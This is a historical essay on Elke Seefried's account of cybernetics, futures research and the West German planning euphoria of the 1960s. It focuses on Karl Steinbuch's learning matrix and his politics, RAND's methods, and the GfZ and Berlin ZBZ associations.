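# Elke Seefried on cybernetics and the West German planning euphoria of the 1960s

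## Seefried's history and the origins of futures research, 1945 to the mid-1960s

In the 1960s many politicians, officials and scientists in West Germany came to believe that a government could use scientists' forecasts to plan the country's development years ahead. Historians call this mood the planning euphoria (*Planungseuphorie*). A long economic boom encouraged it, as did Keynesian economics, in which the state is responsible for evening out booms and slumps. It also drew on futures research (*Zukunftsforschung*), a field that formed around 1960 and whose members set out to study, forecast and help shape several possible futures. Many of them took their tools and much of their confidence from cybernetics, the science of communication and control in machines, organisms and societies.

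Historians had written little about futures research before Elke Seefried, who now holds a chair in modern history and cultures of knowledge at RWTH Aachen University. She started on the subject in Augsburg in 2007. In 2013 the University of Munich accepted her manuscript as a habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies German academics for a professorship, and she published it as *Zukünfte* ("Futures") in 2015. The book won three research prizes. She followed it with a short version, *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945* (2017), a survey of how historians study past futures (Seefried 2023), and a revised and expanded English edition, *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024). She also edited a volume on political futures in the twentieth century. Justus Grebe (2022), in *Yesterday's Tomorrow and its Politics*, welcomed it as an extensive overview that also points to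 gaps in the research.

In her 2015 book, Seefried asks how people in the Western industrial countries came to think they could research and plan the future. For West Germany, she also asks how futures researchers' knowledge reached the federal government, why ministers and officials wanted it, and what happened to it on the way. She lists ten aims, most with a thesis, and four of them concern planning. She traces futures research to a sense of a new beginning and to feasibility thinking (*Machbarkeitsdenken*), the assumption that people can reach social goals by technical means if they try hard enough, though she also finds considerable worry about runaway technology. She concludes that the advice futures researchers gave in Bonn caused heavy friction and achieved little, while ideas that reached politicians through public debate had strong effects. She dates the first crisis scenarios to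 1970/71, before the first oil crisis, and argues that the researchers then undermined their own claim to predict and steer the future by increasingly stressing uncertainty.

Seefried chooses not to judge the forecasts by whether they came true, because a forecast can change what people do and so fulfil or defeat itself. If a ministry predicts a shortage of teachers, students may crowd into teacher training and prevent the shortage, so the forecast looks wrong because people believed it. Conversely, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. She therefore thinks that counting correct and incorrect forecasts has little historical value. This is reasonable for a historian who wants to explain why people believed what they did, but it limits what she can say about the failures of planning. If officials shelved a forecast, she can explain why they disliked it, but she can't settle whether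 they were right to distrust it.

Her evidence on the German side is strong. She worked through the files of the Chancellery and several ministries in the Federal Archives in Koblenz, the papers of the main researchers, and records of three West German futures research organisations that had survived in the cellar of a Berlin institute. Her evidence on the American side is thinner because the sociologist Daniel Bell's papers were still closed and she could trace none for Olaf Helmer, the mathematician who did most to develop expert forecasting. She limits her study to the federal executive and leaves out the forecasting departments of large companies, which matters for any general claim about planning. She also acknowledges that it is awkward to analyse how science enters politics using the work of sociologists such as Peter Weingart, who had himself belonged to one of the associations she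 studies.

Seefried's wider framework draws partly on the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who argued that around 1800 people's expectations broke away from their experience, and that this opened a space for plans and utopias. Graf and Herzog (2016) doubt that the scheme applies to the twentieth century. It doesn't settle whether experience and expectation stayed apart, drifted further, or moved closer again once people had better forecasting techniques. The objection probably does little to weaken Seefried's findings about West Germany, which rest on files and letters and don't depend on Koselleck.

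### Cybernetics and the feedback loop

A thermostat works through a feedback loop, in which a device measures a system's output and uses the result to adjust what the system does next. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it switches the heating on, then switches it off when the room reaches 20. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on again, even though the thermostat detects only the temperature and not the open window. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the deviation. In positive feedback, a deviation amplifies itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl.

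The American mathematician Norbert Wiener developed cybernetics out of his work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. He designed a predictor to estimate an enemy aircraft's movements so that gunners could aim. Because his information was incomplete, he used statistics, and he became convinced that the human and mechanical parts of the problem belonged in one calculation. He later argued more broadly that information flows structure biological, technical and social systems in much the same way, and that the same mathematics describes them all. Others, including the physicist Hermann Schmidt in Germany, were working on related ideas. Seefried suggests that Wiener is considered the founder because he was the quickest to publish after 1945.

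Applying this to a society requires treating an economy or a city as a system with measurable outputs. It also requires moving from regulating to steering. A thermostat only holds a value, while the person who chooses that value is steering (Wiener took the word cybernetics from the Greek for a ship's helmsman). A government might then set goals, act, collect data on the effects, and correct its course. Forecasting looked much less hopeless on this view, since planners no longer had to get everything right in advance. As Seefried describes it, they hoped to make forecasts elastic enough to take in every change as it happened.

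The thermostat is an imperfect analogy for politics. Its target is a single number, its thermometer measures what matters, and the boiler reliably warms the room. In politics, people fight over the targets, statistics capture only part of what anyone cares about, and citizens react to being steered. The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel made a version of this objection in the 1960s, arguing that one cannot break human beings down into system elements and that every model of a system leaves something out. Wiener himself warned that authoritarian rulers might misuse the new science and that people might accept a machine's decisions uncritically. Seefried is more suspicious, noting that the advocates of cybernetics talked a great deal about the growing complexity of the modern world while offering cybernetics as the key to it.

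### RAND's methods and their way to West Germany

Cybernetics entered forecasting mainly through American research institutes, above all the RAND Corporation in California. General Henry Arnold of the US Air Force had started RAND as a project at Douglas Aircraft with $10 million from his research budget, and in 1948 it became an independent non-profit organisation. Its methods grew out of wartime operations research, in which mathematicians had worked out how to make the best use of existing equipment, for example at what depth a bomb dropped on a submarine should explode. RAND's analysts moved on to choosing between future weapons systems, where much was unknown and half the difficulty was deciding what the goals should be. In this work, called systems analysis, they studied a problem as a set of interacting parts, often with a computer model, to compare possible decisions. Seefried thinks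 RAND also talked the method up. Other institutes and companies used very similar techniques under other names.

Simulation was one of its main tools. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how a neutron behaves when it meets plutonium, which nobody could test in a real series of trials, so he built a mathematical model, ran it many times with pseudorandom numbers and recorded the distribution of outcomes. At RAND, the physicist Herman Kahn used the same technique to model American bombers attacking Soviet defences. Seefried objects that the method suits cases where the laws stay constant, as they do for neutrons, whereas political situations keep changing.

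In the early 1950s Helmer's team used the Delphi method to estimate how many bombs a particular war plan would require. Seven experts answered a questionnaire, received a summary of the results, and answered again, for five rounds in all. They never met, because the team feared that they would stick to their positions or defer to the most persuasive speaker. Their estimates tended to converge, which could mean that the group was approaching the truth, but could also mean that people move towards a published average. In 1964 Helmer and the engineer Theodore Gordon asked more than eighty experts, most of them engineers, physicists and mathematicians, about the next fifty years. The typical respondent expected people to mine the moon and fly to Mars by 2000, and to control ageing by chemical means by the early 2020s. A quarter expected a major war within 25 years.

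These forecasts also show where Seefried's refusal to judge predictions by their accuracy is weakest. The panel's failed prediction of a lunar mine can't be explained as a self-defeating prophecy, because nobody abandoned such a mine in response to it. The panel also predicted a world population of seven billion in 2050, expecting wider use of birth control, but the population passed that figure around 2011. Such errors are informative about the period, since most of those about machines reflect a belief that engineers would soon build whatever they could imagine.

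West Germans had particular reasons to look to America. Until 1955 they were banned from research in aviation, rocketry and nuclear physics, and their own tradition of large state laboratories was associated with National Socialism. Ideas travelled through networks such as the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist association of intellectuals funded by the Ford Foundation and, as became public in the 1960s, the CIA. Its German members included Willy Brandt, later chancellor. The Ford Foundation also gave de Jouvenel's forecasting project in Paris $15,000 in 1961 and half a million dollars from 1962. Seefried argues that Europeans also shaped the field. In her account, RAND's staff had the methods but began to describe themselves as members of a new field only after European and American ideas had come together around 1960.

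### Many futures and three styles

Seefried finds that all the founders of futures research shared three convictions. They felt that science, technology and society were changing ever faster and growing more complex. They trusted new methods to make forecasts over years or decades possible. And they believed that people could choose among many possible futures. The first two convictions are hard to reconcile, because most forecasting extends the past, and the faster things change, the less forecasters can learn from it. Cybernetics probably helped to hide this problem, because a planner who can correct his course along the way seems to need less knowledge of the past.

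The plural "futures" owes most to de Jouvenel. In *L'Art de la conjecture* (1964) he wrote about *futuribles*, a blend of the French words for "future" and "possible", by which he meant the states that seem able to develop from the present one. Which of them comes about depends on decisions people have not yet made, so we can conjecture about the future but not know it. Helmer also wrote of a multitude of possible futures, but the shared plural obscures a considerable difference, because he attached probabilities to them that experts could estimate.

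Seefried distinguishes three "thought styles" to sort such differences. She takes the term from Ludwik Fleck, an immunologist who argued in the 1930s that groups of scientists learn to perceive things in a particular way.

De Jouvenel represents the normative-ontological style, which reflects philosophically on possible and good futures. He had opposed Charles de Gaulle's new constitution in 1958, feared for parliamentary democracy, and wanted a standing forum of experts to inform the government and the public about what might lie ahead. Kahn represents the empirical-positivist style, which models futures research on natural science and relies on extrapolation, scenarios and computer simulation. He insisted that strategists think a nuclear war through to its end, and in 1961 he left RAND to found his own institute. The best-known West German representative of the empirical-positivist style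 was the engineer Karl Steinbuch. Robert Jungk, a writer and peace campaigner, represents the critical-emancipatory style, whose followers sought a different society through public participation. He had attacked the American faith in technology in the 1950s, and he later invented the "future workshop", which involved the people most affected by a political decision in the planning.

These portraits are convincing, but the styles may not separate people as cleanly as Seefried needs, and Jungk is the hardest case. When the Berlin Center for Futures Research (ZBZ) opened in 1968, it announced that people were giving up the fatalistic notion of an unforeseeable and inevitable future. Jungk wrote the text, as Seefried records in a note, and she opens her English edition by showing how closely it echoes a passage that Helmer had published at RAND the year before. Yet she treats the ZBZ, whose leading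 figures were engineers and systems analysts, as a stronghold of the empirical-positivist style and of what she calls steering euphoria (*Steuerungseuphorie*), the belief that researchers could measure and steer whole social systems.

So Jungk, the leading critic of technocracy, wrote the manifesto of a technocratic institute and drew on RAND's ideas. This seems to fit his wider thinking. By the 1960s he had warmed to the promise of technology and wanted to combine planning with participation, and Seefried puts "steering utopias" in the title of her chapter on Mankind 2000, the peace network he helped to found. Still, comparing the two passages partly supports her. Helmer wrote of probabilities that experts could estimate and "to some extent" manipulate. Jungk borrowed the idea but changed its tone, dropping the probabilities, speaking of great social responsibility, and calling on people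 to stop being spectators of contemporary history.

The other styles also overlap. De Jouvenel doubted systems analysis but used its categories in his arguments, and in 1962 he travelled to the United States and talked to RAND's head of strategy. Helmer, on the empirical side, built his best-known method on the intuitions of experts and asked them what was urgently needed as well as what was likely. Seefried has also interpreted the label *Futurologie* in two ways. In 2015 she wrote that West Germans used it to stress that the field was scientific, and in 2024 that it implied emancipatory, left-wing approaches. Both may be true, since Ossip Flechtheim, the political scientist who championed the word, was left-wing and wanted the field to be a science. The styles seem most useful for explaining which disciplines people came from and which political experiences preceded their entry into the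 field, and much less useful for predicting what a given person would sign in 1968.

In her 2018 history of the field, the Swedish historian Jenny Andersson makes a single distinction, between the future as something to control and the future as a work of human imagination. Seefried reports this distinction but disputes a separate claim, which she attributes to Andersson and others, that futures research was purely a social science project. The importance of cybernetics and systems analysis, both rooted in natural science, supports Seefried's objection. Andersson's distinction is simple, but Jungk's 1968 text fits both sides of it, since he appealed to people's imagination to interest them in steering. Belief in steering had evidently spread well beyond the engineers by then.

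## Karl Steinbuch and the case for a cybernetic state, 1958 to 1969

Seefried considers Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) the most eloquent public advocate of science and technology in 1960s West Germany. He came to forecasting from industry. After a doctorate in physics, he headed development at Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), a telecommunications and computer firm in Stuttgart, from 1948 to 1958. His team there finished the ER-56, which Reiner Hartenstein, later one of his graduate students, describes as Europe's first fully transistorised digital computer. Steinbuch also automated the ordering system of the mail-order company Quelle and coined the word *Informatik*, now the German term for computer science, in the process.

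In 1958 Steinbuch took up a chair in telecommunications at the technical university in Karlsruhe, although he had no habilitation. Aumann (2007), in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, reports that the university wanted someone with a strong practical bent. Steinbuch's main interest was machines that learn. In a lecture in June 1959 he explained that the hard part of using computers was writing the programs. This had become routine for numerical tasks, but nobody had even a working hypothesis for translating a text. He wanted a machine that would find the steps for itself. It would try out possible actions in an internal model of the outside world and carry out only the one that gave the desired result there.

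Planners later hoped to do something close to this with a whole country. In the same lecture, Steinbuch said the obstacle was that computers had too little memory to model a complicated world. Such machines could work only where fairly simple models were good enough.

### The learning matrix

His first attempt at such a machine, the *Lernmatrix* ("learning matrix") of 1961, was much more limited. It imitated a conditioned reflex, like that of Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came with food.

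*An Associative Memory Approach to Healthcare Monitoring and Decision Making* describes how the device works. It is a grid in which each column stands for a feature and each row for a meaning, with a connecting element at every crossing. In the learning phase, the operator switches on the columns for an object's features and the row for its meaning at the same time, which forms connections between them. Afterwards the operator can enter the features alone and read off the meaning, or the reverse.

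Here is an invented illustration with three letters and four features. Every connection starts at 0 and grows by 1 whenever its feature and its meaning occur together. After the operator has shown each letter twice, the grid looks like this:

| | Bar at top | Stroke in middle | Bar at bottom | Stroke at left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| I | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

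Suppose someone enters a T with a smudge along the bottom, so that the first three columns are on. Row T adds up to 4, while rows L and I each add up to 2. The highest total wins, so the answer is still T. A clean I produces a tie, because only the middle stroke is on and rows T and I both add up to 2. An engineer can fix this by giving the absence of each feature its own column, but that doubles the size of the grid. The 1969 *Lernmatrix* at ZKM, the centre for art and media in Karlsruhe, needs two hundred relays to learn and recognise five vowels in upper and lower case.

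In August 1960 Steinbuch described the matrix to an SEL director as "a magic wand for learning processes", but admitted that he could hardly name an immediate use for it. SEL withdrew from the project in November 1961 and no other company took it up. By about 1970 his institute had stopped trying to build it, because researchers could now simulate learning processes on ordinary computers.

Aumann concludes that the matrix left no lasting traces in science or industry. He is right about industry but probably too harsh about science. Kohonen (1972) explicitly presented a new associative memory, which retrieves a stored item from a cue, as a replacement for Steinbuch's matrix. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) still lists Steinbuch's work as the earliest of this kind in electronics and computer science.

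### From a circuit to the human mind

Steinbuch drew much larger conclusions from the device in his bestseller *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Human", 1961). He argued that all we observe of mental functions is that people take in, process, store and give out information. He saw nothing in this that required an explanation beyond physics, so he thought scientists should be able to analyse thought as rationally as metabolism. His "thesis of cybernetics" was that the arrangement and physical interaction of an organism's parts can in principle explain its mental processes completely. As evidence, he pointed to machines that could now do things people had thought only humans could do. Some objected that a machine only does what someone has programmed it to do. He replied that an apprentice also learns from others, and that if intelligence had to arise without any contact with the outside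 world, humans wouldn't have it either.

Aumann considers this reasoning circular. Steinbuch knew little physiology, so he built the matrix to match what he imagined the brain to be doing, then cited it as evidence of how the brain works. Colleagues were also sceptical. The computer pioneer Friedrich L. Bauer told Aumann in 2006 that the matrix was "utter humbug", and the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein granted that it contained a new idea but denied that it could model memory or intelligence.

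The charge of circularity is fair if the claim is that brains work like the matrix. It applies less to the weaker claim that a simple circuit can learn to classify signs, and that this kind of learning therefore needs nothing non-physical. Steinbuch often kept to the weaker claim. He wrote that brains and computers share neither substance nor structure, only the fact that both achieve things we call mental. He made a larger leap when he generalized from a few functions that engineers had imitated to all the functions of the mind, and his only evidence for it was the trend.

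### The argument for planning

In the mid-1960s Steinbuch moved from research to lectures, broadcasts and popular books such as *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society", 1966) and *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed", 1968). Seefried notes that he did not follow the shift from analogue to digital technology. His institute remained active, however. He supervised 29 doctoral theses during the decade, and the Defence Ministry funded almost all of the institute's work on pattern recognition and adaptive systems.

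As Seefried reconstructs it, Steinbuch's case for planning starts from the claim that innovations follow each other ever faster, because more people work in development and computers make their research more efficient. Both causes were real, but they are measures of effort. Twice as many engineers won't necessarily change daily life twice as fast, especially if the easier inventions come first.

Steinbuch then argued that this acceleration was dangerous. With the military use of nuclear energy in mind, he compared technical progress to an uncontrolled vehicle going faster and faster. Seefried thinks he dramatised the crisis partly to win attention for his own remedy. She may well be right, but nuclear weapons were dangerous whatever his motive. His argument that this danger called for planning seems weak, because governments can also limit a technology through treaties, bans and liability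 laws, none of which requires a forecast of how society will develop.

Much depends on whether forecasters can know enough. Steinbuch thought that technology would cause the biggest changes of the coming decades, and that technical change was also the easiest kind to predict because innovations are expensive and take a long time to develop. This reasoning is sensible for large projects that are already under way, but it is much less help in predicting which projects will succeed. Steinbuch knew his own invention, the learning matrix, better than anyone, and it had patents and a large company behind it, but it did not have the great future he forecast. Even someone who correctly foresees a device may have little idea how people will use it, which is usually what a government needs to know.

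Steinbuch seems to have partly recognized this. Günther Heyder's *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft* (1968), an admiring review in a trade-union journal, quotes a passage from *Falsch programmiert* in which Steinbuch says that people will increasingly have to act sensibly in situations nobody can think out in advance. He wanted schools to teach logic, semantics and cybernetics for this reason. That is good advice, but it's hard to reconcile with his confidence elsewhere in "accurate forecasts".

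Finally, Steinbuch defined futures research narrowly, as the use of proven methods, above all mathematics, to reach certain or probable statements about the future. Intelligent individuals would supply ideas, experts would criticise them, and large computers would work out how the facts affect one another. He gave the computers the decisive role and did not want to poll the general public. Yet he ran no computer simulations himself. Seefried describes his forecasts as rather one-dimensional extrapolations of trends, mostly about computers becoming faster and storing more.

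Two of these forecasts concerned everyday life. Public "information banks" would gather information from statistical offices and other large data stores, and officials and citizens would consult them over the telephone network instead of opening an encyclopaedia. Teaching machines would partly replace teachers in elementary schools. They would deliver lessons in small steps by telephone line and test pupils with multiple-choice questions.

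Steinbuch's forecast of information banks was good, as people now look most things up over a network. Seefried doesn't judge the accuracy of his forecasts, but criticises the assumption behind them that every answer is either right or wrong. This criticism fits the teaching machine better than the information bank, where a user can find conflicting accounts of the same subject. Steinbuch's success came from extending one unusually steady trend, in computer hardware, so it's poor evidence that anyone could forecast a whole society.

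### "Rational" and the cybernetic state

Seefried writes that Steinbuch used the word "rational" almost as a magic formula, and she distinguishes three meanings. Often he meant scientific, in the sense that a rational thinker orders observations and looks for causes and effects. He expected the final test of a train of thought's rationality to be whether a computer could reproduce it. He also meant free of ideology. He thought ideologies, above all those that claimed the superiority of a people or race, belonged to an age before science had secured its insights. Especially in 1968 and 1969, he also used the word to mean critical and enlightened, the attitude of citizens who want a say and don't simply obey.

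Something can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A citizen may criticise a government with moral arguments that no computer could reproduce, for example, and a computable plan may serve a racist goal. Because one word covered all these meanings, Steinbuch could make doubts about his methods look like hostility to reason.

In *Falsch programmiert*, Steinbuch described harmless family men who signed deportation orders under the Nazis as correctly as they had once signed delivery notes for children's milk. He blamed a German philosophical tradition, which he called the *Hinterwelt* ("world behind"), for separating thought from action. But the officials in his example lacked moral judgement, not orderly procedure, and it's unclear how a computable kind of reason would have supplied it. Steinbuch did concede that rationalism can't comfort anyone or replace faith, so he was less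 narrow than some of his slogans suggest.

Steinbuch's political ideal was a "cybernetic state", which he carefully distinguished from the "technical state" of the sociologist Helmut Schelsky. *Von Unsinn bis Untergang* (Hahn 2006) notes that Schelsky had set off a debate about technocracy and the role of experts at the beginning of the 1960s. In Schelsky's technical state, the available technology largely determines what has to be done. Politicians carry out what experts find necessary, and voters have less and less to decide. *‚Werkzeuge der Geschichte‘* (Schwarz 2015) quotes Schelsky's remark from 1957 that the old utopias had worn out and that new technical possibilities were taking their place.

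Steinbuch wanted a state that worked as perfectly as possible but served only goals that people had consciously chosen. He saw the human being as the steersman who set those goals, and he told his readers not to let supposed practical constraints (*Sachzwänge*) mislead them. He also wanted utopias back, provided they were concrete enough for people to criticise.

In principle this is a large difference from Schelsky, but Steinbuch didn't explain how people who disagree would agree on common goals. He wrote that everyone who suffers from wrong decisions has a right to take part in decision-making. He also wrote that the advice of anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists should count for more than "old parchments" when a society works out its values, and he wanted far-sighted scientists to run early-warning systems. If experts advise on the goals, watch for dangers and calculate the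 means, other citizens may have little left to decide.

### From the Social Democrats to the CSU

The talk of participation came at a convenient time, when the Social Democrats (SPD), then in coalition with the Christian Democrats, were presenting themselves as the party of reform. Steinbuch moved closer to them in 1968 and 1969 and spoke at a party conference in Bavaria. Until then he had insisted that futures researchers should observe from a distance and not proclaim goals. Now he wanted them to work out desirable futures together with groups in society. Seefried thinks he was adapting to the party and the spirit of the times, and she finds his new position hollow because he demanded "sober, quantifying analyses" at the same time.

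After the SPD's Willy Brandt formed a government in 1969, Steinbuch publicly withdrew his support from the party. Seefried suggests that he did so "perhaps" also because he had not been given a ministry. He later moved towards the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party.

Seefried sees no real change of conviction in this. She counts Steinbuch among the technocratic conservatives, who welcomed technical progress while keeping conservative values, and she thinks he found both in the CSU. Her best evidence is his remark that critical consciousness, "rightly understood", is conservative, since people can sometimes preserve what is valuable in a fast-changing world only by using new methods. Steinbuch had also lived through the collapse of 1945 as a soldier and owed his career to technology, and Seefried suggests that cybernetics gave him a form of order that National Socialism had not tainted. This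 is plausible, but it is again a conjecture about his motives.

*Falsch programmiert* fits her reading badly. Heyder quotes long passages in which Steinbuch declares himself a democratic socialist, calls for social control of raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication, and complains that trade balances and share prices shape society's values more than human welfare does. Heyder was writing for trade unionists and no doubt chose passages to please them, and Seefried could reply that Steinbuch was again courting the SPD. But the SPD had given up nationalisation as a general aim in 1959, so Steinbuch had little reason to go this far if he only wanted its favour.

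Other accounts also suggest that Steinbuch moved away from the socialism of 1968. The subtitle of Anton Guhl's 2020 article on him, *Kurskorrekturen eines Technokraten* ("Course Corrections of a Technocrat"), refers to his political turn to the right after 1970. *Karl Steinbuch*, an encyclopaedia entry that cites Guhl, lists among his later books one whose subtitle asks whether Germans have to live with "the leftist lie".

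"Technocrat" therefore seems a safer label than "conservative", at least for the 1960s. Even his socialism was technocratic, since he argued that perfected technology would eventually make social control unavoidable. His belief in planning also outlasted his support for the SPD. Archivportal-D's *Manuskripte 1970/71*, a list of his papers, includes two texts from November 1971. One is "Plea for a Rational Planning of the Future", written as a lecture for the publishing company Burda, and the other is on managers' responsibility for the future, written for an educational body of Bavarian business.

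## Two associations for the future, 1967 to 1972

In the mid-1960s many West German scientists and managers feared that the United States was leaving them behind in research. The OECD, an organisation of Western industrial countries, had described a "technological gap" across the Atlantic. Werner Holste, a mechanical engineer on the board of the Duisburg machine builder DEMAG, wanted to help close it. At a plastics fair in October 1967 he announced the coming "plastics age", complained that the federal government had done nothing for futures research, and called for a national institute to coordinate it. He also had business in mind, saying in 1969 that futures research would help markets and individual companies to grow.

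Holste found an ally in Rüdiger Proske, a Social Democrat and television journalist who had been making a popular series about the future since 1961. Proske wanted an association that would include people's ideas about society as well as the interests of industry. In November 1967 they met Jungk and a few others in a Hamburg hotel, and on 8 December they held the founding meeting of the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen (GfZ, "Society for Questions of the Future") in Duisburg.

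Holste became chairman. Proske, Steinbuch, Flechtheim, the Swiss economist Bruno Fritsch and the Berlin sociologist Helmut Klages joined him on the board. Jungk sat on a larger action committee with Günter Friedrichs, who ran the automation department of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, and Rüdiger Altmann, who had advised the Christian Democratic chancellor Ludwig Erhard and now worked for the chambers of industry and commerce. Such a mixed group could agree only on broad aims. The GfZ would pass knowledge about the future between scientists, companies, officials and the public, and would do no research of its own.

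Its money came mainly from Volkswagen. Holste, who had moved there as head of research, obtained a promise of funding that the press put at 150,000 marks. The minutes record donations of 50,600 marks in 1969 and 25,000 in early 1970, probably from Volkswagen, totaling about half that sum. The donations paid for an office and a small newsletter.

The GfZ asked the state for far more. After Brandt's government took office in 1969, the GfZ called for at least six large institutes for futures research, each with at least a hundred staff and about eight million marks a year, mostly from public funds. The total, at least 48 million marks a year, was about 57 times the 837,000 marks that the research ministry gave in 1969 to the Heidelberg Studiengruppe für Systemforschung ("Study Group for Systems Research"), which had 81 permanent staff. Friedrichs led the work on the proposal, which included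 institutes for peace research and for the effects of technology on jobs. Seefried calls the proposal almost utopian, and the government did not act on it.

### The Berlin Center and its engineers

The Heidelberg group had already brought many of the methods to West Germany. The chemist Helmut Krauch and several colleagues founded it in 1958 to study how technology changes society, and the ministry for atomic energy soon began funding it. In 1962 some of its members visited RAND and returned convinced that systems analysis could help a government plan research. Krauch also worried about the influence of the military and industry on American science, and by the late 1960s he was looking for ways to involve citizens. In one experiment he had ministry officials and students rank the government's research programmes. Both groups preferred data processing, education and medicine to military and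 space research, which did not match government spending. Since systems analysts could take an interest in participation, the one-sidedness of the early ZBZ needs further explanation.

The ZBZ began at the Technical University of Berlin. Klages, who directed the university's institute of sociology, got Jungk a visiting post in futures research there in January 1968. In February they founded the center with Heinz Hermann Koelle, the professor of space technology, who became its first chairman. Jungk liked the idea of West Berlin as a bridge between Western and Eastern thinking about planning. The founders also hoped to get some of the special subsidies the city attracted.

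Koelle went to the United States in the 1950s to work for the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and was a director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center before he returned to Berlin in 1965. He brought back from the Apollo programme the method of systems engineering, in which engineers treat a large project as one system and plan all its parts together. He wanted to apply this method to political decisions. He said the ZBZ should produce tangible results quickly and with little effort, and not write "thick reports".

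Its membership suited him. About a third of the members were engineers. Natural scientists, economists and scholars in the humanities made up about 15 per cent each, and social scientists only 5 per cent. The rest were journalists, lawyers and doctors. Applicants needed academic or professional qualifications and the approval of existing members. Membership rose from 90 in the autumn of 1968 to 171 in 1973, but the paid research staff stayed small, with eight people in 1969, fifteen in 1971 and eleven in 1973.

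The ZBZ had no basic funding. It applied to the Berlin Senate and the federal government for a regular grant, at first without success, so it depended mainly on commissions from them and hired staff when a contract came in. Companies mostly took their commissions elsewhere, and Koelle feared that they would not welcome criticism. The ZBZ's journal, which had a print run of 3,000 and sold for five marks, lost money.

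To win commissions, the ZBZ offered models of energy supply, transport, universities and cities, and even of a world government and the division of Germany. Seefried concludes that its leaders no longer cared much what they studied, since they thought their method would work on anything. She adds that by claiming to cover every field, they raised politicians' expectations and then had to compete with specialists.

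Jungk publicly called for the "democratization" of futures research with the participation of all social classes, and he wanted researchers to publish their results in plain language even if doing so made them less efficient. These calls had little effect at first. The ZBZ held public discussions but reached only a small, specialised audience, partly because few outsiders could follow its cybernetic jargon.

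The finances probably explain much of this. Jungk sat on the advisory board, while Koelle and Klages ran the projects, and the clients were ministries that wanted help with decisions. Klages did little to balance Koelle's influence. He wrote about imagination and "concrete utopia", but he too saw computer simulation as the central method and wanted comprehensive planning for the whole of society. Koelle's training also mattered. At NASA, President Kennedy had already set the goal of sending Americans to the moon, and an engineer used to working this way could easily treat a government's goals as given.

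In 1969 Koelle's working group published a diagram meant to show a modern decision process. It includes the wishes of the state, its resources and the flow of data, but no citizens. Seefried thinks this was no accident. But she may draw the line between the technocrats and their critics too sharply here, because the group listed Flechtheim as a contributor. The group also warned in its paper that what is technically rational may not be politically rational.

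### Measuring civilization

Koelle's most ambitious design appeared in the first issue of the ZBZ's journal. He called it SEMPE, from the German for "a socio-economic model of planet Earth", and wanted it to measure the state of civilization and its rate of progress. He divided civilization into eight areas: the national economy, the standard of living, education, transport, government, the sense of community, mentality and morality. He chose 81 indicators for these areas, and Seefried can hardly believe that he meant the model seriously.

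Such a model could have been useful as an orderly collection of statistics. If literacy rose while roads deteriorated, a reader would see both. But any single rate of progress calculated from these figures would depend on how they were weighted. Suppose there are only two indicators, and the standard of living rises by 10 per cent while the sense of community falls by 10 per cent. Civilization has advanced by about 3 per cent if the standard of living counts double, but declined by the same amount if the sense of community does. The data are the same in both cases, and no further measurement can settle which weights are right.

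Some of the 81 figures were also much less reliable than others, because analysts can simply count kilometres of railway but must decide what counts as moral before they can measure morality. Still, Seefried's ridicule goes a little too far if she means that any attempt to measure progress across countries is absurd. The United Nations has published its Human Development Index since 1990, and people find it useful although its weights are debatable. The index covers only health, education and income, and is not meant to measure a civilization's morals.

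The philosopher Karl Popper had raised a more basic objection to forecasting. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history by rational methods, because it depends heavily on what people come to know. Nobody can work out today what people will discover only tomorrow, since anyone who did so would already have made the discovery. Hermann Lübbe, a German philosopher, argued similarly that the more a civilization depends on new knowledge, the less it can know about its own future.

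Klages replied that futures research was indeed very risky and that researchers must always be ready to revise their hypotheses. But he thought computers could help, because researchers could run a simulation repeatedly with different goals and compare the consequences. They would start from what people wanted to achieve rather than merely extend existing trends.

This is a good answer to the claim that planners need certainty. A transport ministry can reasonably ask what would happen to traffic if it built one road and not another. It doesn't answer Popper, though, because a computer can vary only the factors in its model, and nobody can include an invention that doesn't exist yet. Klages's comprehensive planning also makes revision harder because, as Popper had pointed out, planners who change many things at once can't tell which measure caused which result, so they learn little from their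 mistakes.

### The GfZ falls apart, 1969 to 1970

The quarrel in the GfZ was about who should decide what the future ought to look like. It began in March 1968, when Jungk declined Steinbuch's request to review *Falsch programmiert* for the weekly *Die Zeit*. Jungk agreed with the book's call for people to shape the future responsibly, but he found its picture of human beings so narrow that people who fit it couldn't design a more humane society. Steinbuch was deeply hurt.

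Holste provoked the first open conflict. In April 1969 the research minister announced at the Hanover trade fair that companies would set up an industrial institute to study long-term trends in technology. Holste and other GfZ members had prepared it, and Volkswagen's management described the GfZ as one of the institute's initiators. But most of the action committee heard of it only just before the fair or afterwards. Jungk accused the board of "semi-totalitarian methods". He wrote to Holste that some members seemed to have used the GfZ to pass themselves off as objective researchers, and would now drop it like the first stage of a rocket.

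Holste wanted companies and scientists to work together as they did in the German Atomic Forum, an industry body. His case was reasonable, and few people in Britain or the United States objected to such arrangements. Jungk feared that industrial funders would decide which futures anyone studied. Seefried explains that researchers who shared his critical-emancipatory style saw knowledge of the future as a source of power, so they wanted ordinary people to help produce it. Friedrichs objected for a more practical reason: he thought Volkswagen was trying to get taxpayers to help pay for its basic research.

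Holste resigned in July 1969. His successor, a chemist at the German branch of BP, tried to reconcile the two sides, but in 1970 Volkswagen withheld another large donation and the GfZ had to close its office. The industrial institute opened in February 1970 with 31 researchers and 60 member companies. Holste had hoped for a budget of 10 to 15 million marks, but the institute started with just over one million. It closed at the end of 1973. According to a business magazine, the members saw little point in paying for studies that their competitors could also read. Jungk's fear that industry would take over futures research therefore proved exaggerated.

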